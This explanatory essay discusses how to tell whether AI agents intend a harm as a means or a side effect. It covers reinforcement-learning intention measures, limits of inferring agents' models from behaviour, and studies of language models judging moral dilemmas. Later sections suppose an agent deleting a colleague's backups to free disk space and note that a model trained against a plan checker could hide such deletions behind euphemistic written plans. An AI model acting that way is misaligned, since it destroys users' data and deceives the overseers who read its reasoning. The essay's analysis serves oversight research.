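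Suppose the household robot learns to get the coin this way. It receives a reward of 1 when it has the coin, each step of delay reduces the reward's value by a tenth, and trying something impossible has no effect. After enough practice, the robot has this table:

| State | Value of smashing | Value of taking |
|---|---|---|
| Bank whole, coin inside, baby asleep | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Bank broken, coin loose, baby awake | 0.9 | 1 |

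The robot picks the higher number in each row, so it smashes the bank and then takes the coin, just as the planner did. But the table doesn't record that smashing the bank loosens the coin, or that the robot can take the coin only when it is loose. The broken bank, the loose coin and the crying baby always occurred together in training, so they share a row and its numbers.

With a simulation of the room, we can still delete the baby's waking and see what happens, in two ways. If we replay the same two actions, the robot gets the coin, so the test classifies the waking as a side effect. If we let the robot choose its second action again, it faces a broken bank, a loose coin and a sleeping baby, and its table has no row for that state. If it then does nothing, the coin stays where it fell, and the test classifies the waking as a means. A neural network in place of the table would produce some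 action in the new state, but not necessarily the right one.

Replaying the robot's actions shows what the plan requires, while letting the robot choose again shows what that robot relies on, which can include things that just happened to be present whenever it practised.

### Whether a lookup table can intend anything

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free agents can intend outcomes. They compare these agents to people acting quickly out of habit, which some psychologists call System 1 thinking. Philosophers generally accept that people can act intentionally without deliberating. Ashton and Franklin warn that psychologists dispute the division into two systems, so the comparison is not evidence that the agents resemble people.

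Their main argument uses a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, on which someone intends an outcome if three things are true:

1. She wants the outcome.
2. She believes that her action might bring it about.
3. She acts because of that belief.

A reward for an outcome can stand in for wanting it. Training makes an action more likely if it has tended to produce the outcome, and this can stand in for believing that the action will produce the outcome and acting on that belief. Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch the notion of belief too far, since a model-free agent cannot predict what its action will do.

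They therefore suggest another of Duff's tests, which asks whether the agent would regard the action as a failure if the effect did not occur. Some agents store the reward they expect from each state, so an observer could look for something like disappointment, a drop in expected reward when an effect fails to occur. If the bank broke and the coin stuck inside, the robot's expected reward should drop, at least if it had met such a state in training. If the baby stayed asleep, our robot would have no stored value for that state. If it had also practised with babies who sleep through anything, it would have a stored value of 1 for that state, and its expected reward would not drop.

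Two robots could thus behave identically in the ordinary room but have different intentions under this test, because they trained in different rooms. Ashton and Franklin similarly conclude that we can call a model-free agent intentional only when we consider it together with its training environment.

They expect harm to come more often from agents pursuing a legitimate goal than from agents rewarded for harm, so they adopt Bratman's view that consistency requires treating the necessary means to an intended end as intended too. If a recommender system can keep its users engaged only by changing their preferences, it may intend to change them. Someone outside the system has to do the causal analysis that establishes this.

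That person faces the closeness problem again. The system needs users to keep clicking, and an analyst could say either that it needs their tastes to change or that the change is a by-product of showing them videos that get clicks. The reward counts only clicks, so it doesn't determine which description is correct.

Engineers can avoid the question with a shield, a separate program that blocks any action likely to break a safety rule. But a shield that protects the baby's sleep blocks the smashing whether her waking is a means or a side effect. To allow the smashing when her waking is only a side effect, the shield would need to apply one of the tests for means to its own model of the room.

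### Scoring how hard an agent tries

Another approach does not ask what is inside the agent. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare what an agent does with the best and worst it could have done to bring about some event. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states and actions with a probability for each possible result of each action. For any state, a computer can then work out three probabilities of reaching the event:

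- *P*max, if the agent does everything it can to reach it;
- *P*min, if the agent does everything it can to avoid it;
- *P*agent, if the agent follows its actual policy.

The scope of agency is *P*max − *P*min, which measures how much the agent can affect the outcome. The intention quotient is:

(*P*agent − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

The quotient is 1 if the agent did all it could to bring the event about and 0 if it did all it could to prevent it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients over a sequence of states, giving more weight to states where the agent had more influence.

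In their example, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a crossing when the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. They take a quotient of at least 0.75 and a scope of agency of at least 0.5 as evidence of intention. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, because by then it could do little about the collision. They therefore varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution, and examined what the car's policy and two other driving policies would do in the new scenarios.

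| Policy | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The analysis depends on how one defines the event. In this example, a "collision" means that the car and the pedestrian are within five metres of each other. (The printed formula requires this along either axis, but probably should require it along both.) A car that habitually passes people at four metres would therefore score as if it were trying to hit them.

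Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), treats a high score as evidence of intention but not proof, since an agent acting at random might earn one by chance. An agent that does intend the event may also score below 1 because its training stopped early, it is balancing several goals, or it trained in a slightly different world. So the second car's 0.53 could come from a half-hearted attempt to hit the pedestrian or from hurried, careless driving.

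### The same score for the switch and the push

The measure does not test whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Suppose the event is the workman's death in the case of the bystander at the switch. Turning the trolley makes his death certain and leaving it alone makes his death impossible, so a bystander who turns it has a quotient and a scope of agency of 1. The bystander who pushes the heavy man gets the same two scores. Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow the analyst to leave some policies out of the comparison, but this does not separate the two cases. If we compare only policies that save the five, each bystander has one option left and a scope of agency of zero.

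The measure works better if the bystanders can take precautions. Suppose the one on the bridge can strap armour on the heavy man before pushing him, and the one at the switch can shout a warning before turning the trolley. Each precaution cuts the victim's chance of dying to one in ten, the armour by protecting him from the impact and the warning by letting him jump clear. If both bystanders take their precautions, the death has a quotient of 0.1 in each case. The trolley hitting the man has a quotient of 0.1 at the switch but still 1 on the bridge, because the plan there requires the collision.

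This is the result Quinn would want, and it agrees with the strict reading that the bystander on the bridge intends the collision but not the death. But it depends on the agent being careful. An agent who doesn't care about the workman and skips the warning has a quotient of 1 at the switch too, although the workman's death is still of no use to him.

The cave case shows the opposite problem. In Cano Córdoba's formulation, an event is a set of states. If the fat man's head is outside the cave, "he is in pieces" and "he is dead" will normally be the same set of states in a model. The two events must therefore get the same score, so the explorers cannot claim to have pursued only one.

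### What behaviour leaves open

Watching an agent may not reveal even what it believes its actions do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer could infer from an agent's behaviour in one environment about its choices in other environments. Unlike the model-free robot, their agent behaves as if it had a model of the world and chose whatever action is best according to that model. They assume that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where we observe it.

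In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects how patients do. Three in five patients do well on treatment A and two in five on treatment B, so the AI prescribes A. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit these facts exactly. The hospital then gives every patient a second drug that holds blood pressure fixed.

| | A, normally | B, normally | A, with second drug | B, with second drug |
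|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3 in 5 | 2 in 5 | 4 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| Second model | 3 in 5 | 2 in 5 | 2 in 5 | 4 in 5 |

An AI using the first model would still prescribe A, but one using the second would switch to B, even though nothing in their earlier behaviour distinguishes them.

Observers can sometimes rule out a decision by an agent if they know exactly what will change, but Bellot and colleagues prove that they never can if they know only that something about certain variables will change, however much behaviour they have recorded. Observers must also assume something about how the reward they see relates to the goal the agent has acquired, because otherwise they cannot rule out any of its later choices from its behaviour.

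They have a similar result about intentions. They say that an AI intends to be fair if, according to its own model, a person's outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Any behaviour is compatible with this, so observers can never show that the AI intends to be unfair. Observers also can never show that it is close to fair.

What the AI believes about harm is somewhat easier to pin down. In the example, a patient is harmed by treatment A if he would have done well on B but does badly on A. It may be that nobody is in this position, or that two in five patients are. The recorded results fit both possibilities and everything in between. (The formula that Bellot and colleagues print for this range seems to contain a slip, since it can imply that a treatment harms people compared with itself.)

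The same reasoning applies to the two causal models of the push, one in which the man's death stops the trolley and one in which the collision does. If everyone a trolley hits dies, an agent using either model makes the same choices. The models can lead to different choices only if someone survives. According to Bellot and colleagues, observing an agent in more environments narrows down which models it could be using, so putting armour on the man, as in Compagno's test, could help to show which one it uses.

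### "Free 40 GB" and "delete her backups"

A language model is a program trained to continue text, and developers can turn one into an agent by letting it issue commands to a computer. Such an agent often writes out a plan first. If asked to save its results on a full disk, it might write "free 40 GB, then save the results" or "delete her backups, then save the results", and the same command may follow either plan.

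With the formal planners, a programmer decided in advance whether the lost backups and the free space were one fact or two. Here the agent being checked supplies the description of its own plan. A checker that reads "free 40 GB" finds no harm in the description. If it reads "delete her backups", it can test whether the results would still be saved if the backups survived, but the test must specify whether the space would be free anyway.

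One answer is to look at the command the agent runs instead of the sentence that states its plan. Even when the instruction is as vague as "clear the largest file", the computer has to clear a particular file, and a log can record that this file was the colleague's only copy. This fits Pruss's idea that an agent accomplishes whatever fulfils its plan, however the agent thinks of it. Here, deleting the colleague's work fulfilled the agent's plan to clear the largest file.

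The log records what the agent did but not why, and even a rule like Quinn's depends on the agent's purpose. To find out whether the agent deleted the backup to free space, a tester could run it again on a copy of the system with a larger disk. If it now leaves the backup alone, it probably did. If it deletes the backup again, it had some other reason or was just tidying up, and the tester would have to change something else to find out which.

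### Language models as judges of means and side effects

Developers could also ask a language model to read a plan and decide whether a harm in it is a means to the plan's goal. The available studies of this approach used models that are now several generations old, so they are more useful as a history of methods than as a guide to current systems.

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers and asked 25 people whether the act in each was permissible, yes or no. Two experts noted which factors were present in each dilemma, including whether the harm was a means or a side effect. People were generally more willing to permit harm as a side effect than as a means. None of the language models tested showed a clear preference of this kind. The best of them, GPT-4, agreed with people on 41.9 per cent of the dilemmas when the possible answers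 were yes, no and ambiguous.

Nie and colleagues estimated each factor's effect by subtracting the average answer for stories without it from the average for stories with it. This does not hold the other factors constant, so if stories with harm as a means also tend to involve pushing somebody, part of the measured difference may come from the pushing. The models' answers also depended on the prompt. An automatic search for better prompts found that adding "James is a consequentialist" raised one older model's agreement with people by 8.1 points, although consequentialists don't think it matters in itself whether a harm is a means or a side effect.

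Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, used a more controlled design, in which GPT-4 filled in templates to produce 50 scenarios with eight versions each. The versions varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether the agent could have prevented it, and whether the agent acted or failed to stop someone else. They tested 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on ten scenarios with mild harms.

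| Change in people's average rating | Permissible | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|
| Means instead of side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | +0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable instead of inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | +0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |

The ranges are 95 per cent credible intervals. People thus distinguished means from side effects, but whether the harm was avoidable mattered more. Both models' ratings moved in the same directions as people's. But on the intention question, the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating, and they agreed with people less than they did on permissibility.

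The stories explicitly describe the harm as a means, so these results do not show that the models could identify the means in a plan themselves. In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park. The text says that "as a means to" improving the facilities, the renovation requires closing a place residents love, which disappoints them. A model could lower its rating in response to that phrase without working out what the plan requires.

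The harm in Noor's story may not be a means. If the builders could somehow work around the visitors, the facilities would improve just as much, so by the harm-deletion test the residents' loss is a side effect. The renovation makes the closure unavoidable, but the workman's death is also unavoidable once the trolley turns, and it is still a side effect. Fränken and colleagues also report that GPT-4 could not reliably keep means and side effects distinct when it wrote both versions together, so they generated the versions separately and had people supervise that stage.

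Neither study varied the wording of a harm while keeping the facts the same. The stories in *MoCa* often differ by only a few words, but those words change what happens. To test for the closeness problem directly, a researcher could show a model the same log of commands twice, once with a summary saying that the agent freed 40 GB and once with a summary saying that it deleted a colleague's backups. If the verdict changed, it would depend on the summary. People might not do better, since calling the man a "heavy object" seems to have affected their answers about the loop case.

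### Written reasoning as a record of the plan

A written plan would be excellent evidence of intention if it recorded everything that led to the action. An explanation requested afterwards is weaker evidence. Ashton and Franklin borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Simon, in which a woman can solve a puzzle but cannot explain her solution without the puzzle or a mental model of it. They argue that a model-free agent has a similar difficulty, and that explaining its behaviour accurately requires access to its training environment. An explanation produced without that access may be plausible but inaccurate.

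Nie and colleagues asked four models to explain some answers that differed from people's, and checked whether the explanations got the facts of the stories right. On the moral stories, the oldest model misstated the facts in three cases out of ten and GPT-4 in none. This shows that GPT-4 had understood the stories, but not that the reasons it gave produced its answers. People in the trolley experiments also often could not give the principle behind their own judgments.

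Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence, because the model uses that text as input when it produces its next step. A tester can check how much the text matters by editing it. Suppose an agent writes "delete her backups to make room" and the tester changes this to "find room without touching her backups". If the agent follows its written plan, it should look for space elsewhere. If it deletes the backups anyway, something other than the written plan is guiding it.

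Even a plan that guides the agent may leave things out. Facts the model doesn't write down can still affect what it does, and "free 40 GB" may be a complete account of its reasoning or a euphemistic summary of it. Training could make this worse. If developers reward a model when a checker finds no harmful means in its written plans, the model can earn the same reward by sparing the backups or by deleting them and describing this as freeing space.

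Written plans are therefore more useful for showing that an agent intended a harm than for showing that it did not. If the agent writes "delete her backups so that she cannot rerun the experiment", and changing that sentence changes what it does, we have good reason to think that it intended the loss itself. If it writes "free 40 GB", it may have deleted the backups only because they took up space, or it may have had another reason that it did not write down.
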